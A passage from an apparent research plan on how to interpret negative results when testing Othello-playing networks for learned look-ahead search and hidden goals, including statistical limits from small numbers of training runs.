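### How to read a negative result

If the winning network showed look-ahead and the random network did not, the difference in training would be the most likely explanation, as the argument from random legal games predicts. If neither network showed look-ahead, the random games might not be why nobody has found it in Othello-GPT. Eight layers may be too few, heuristics may be good enough at the strength the network reached, or the tests may be too weak. Training deeper networks and testing the constructed searcher would help distinguish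 these explanations.

If the network trained to win showed look-ahead but the imitation network did not, the negative result would apply only to imitation training on these games. A network trained on games by people of varied skill might also learn something that a network trained on games by two engines does not.

The number of training runs also limits what a negative result can rule out, because different starting weights can lead to different algorithms. If five runs show no search, search could still form in up to 45% of such runs, at the 95% confidence level. Twenty runs with no search would lower that limit to 14%. Both figures assume that the tests never miss a search.

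If a test shows that a network favours neither corners nor discs, the network might still have another goal, such as leaving its opponent without a move or controlling the edges. A positive result can also fit more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to tell whether their agent was heading for the right-hand end of the level or for the wall there.
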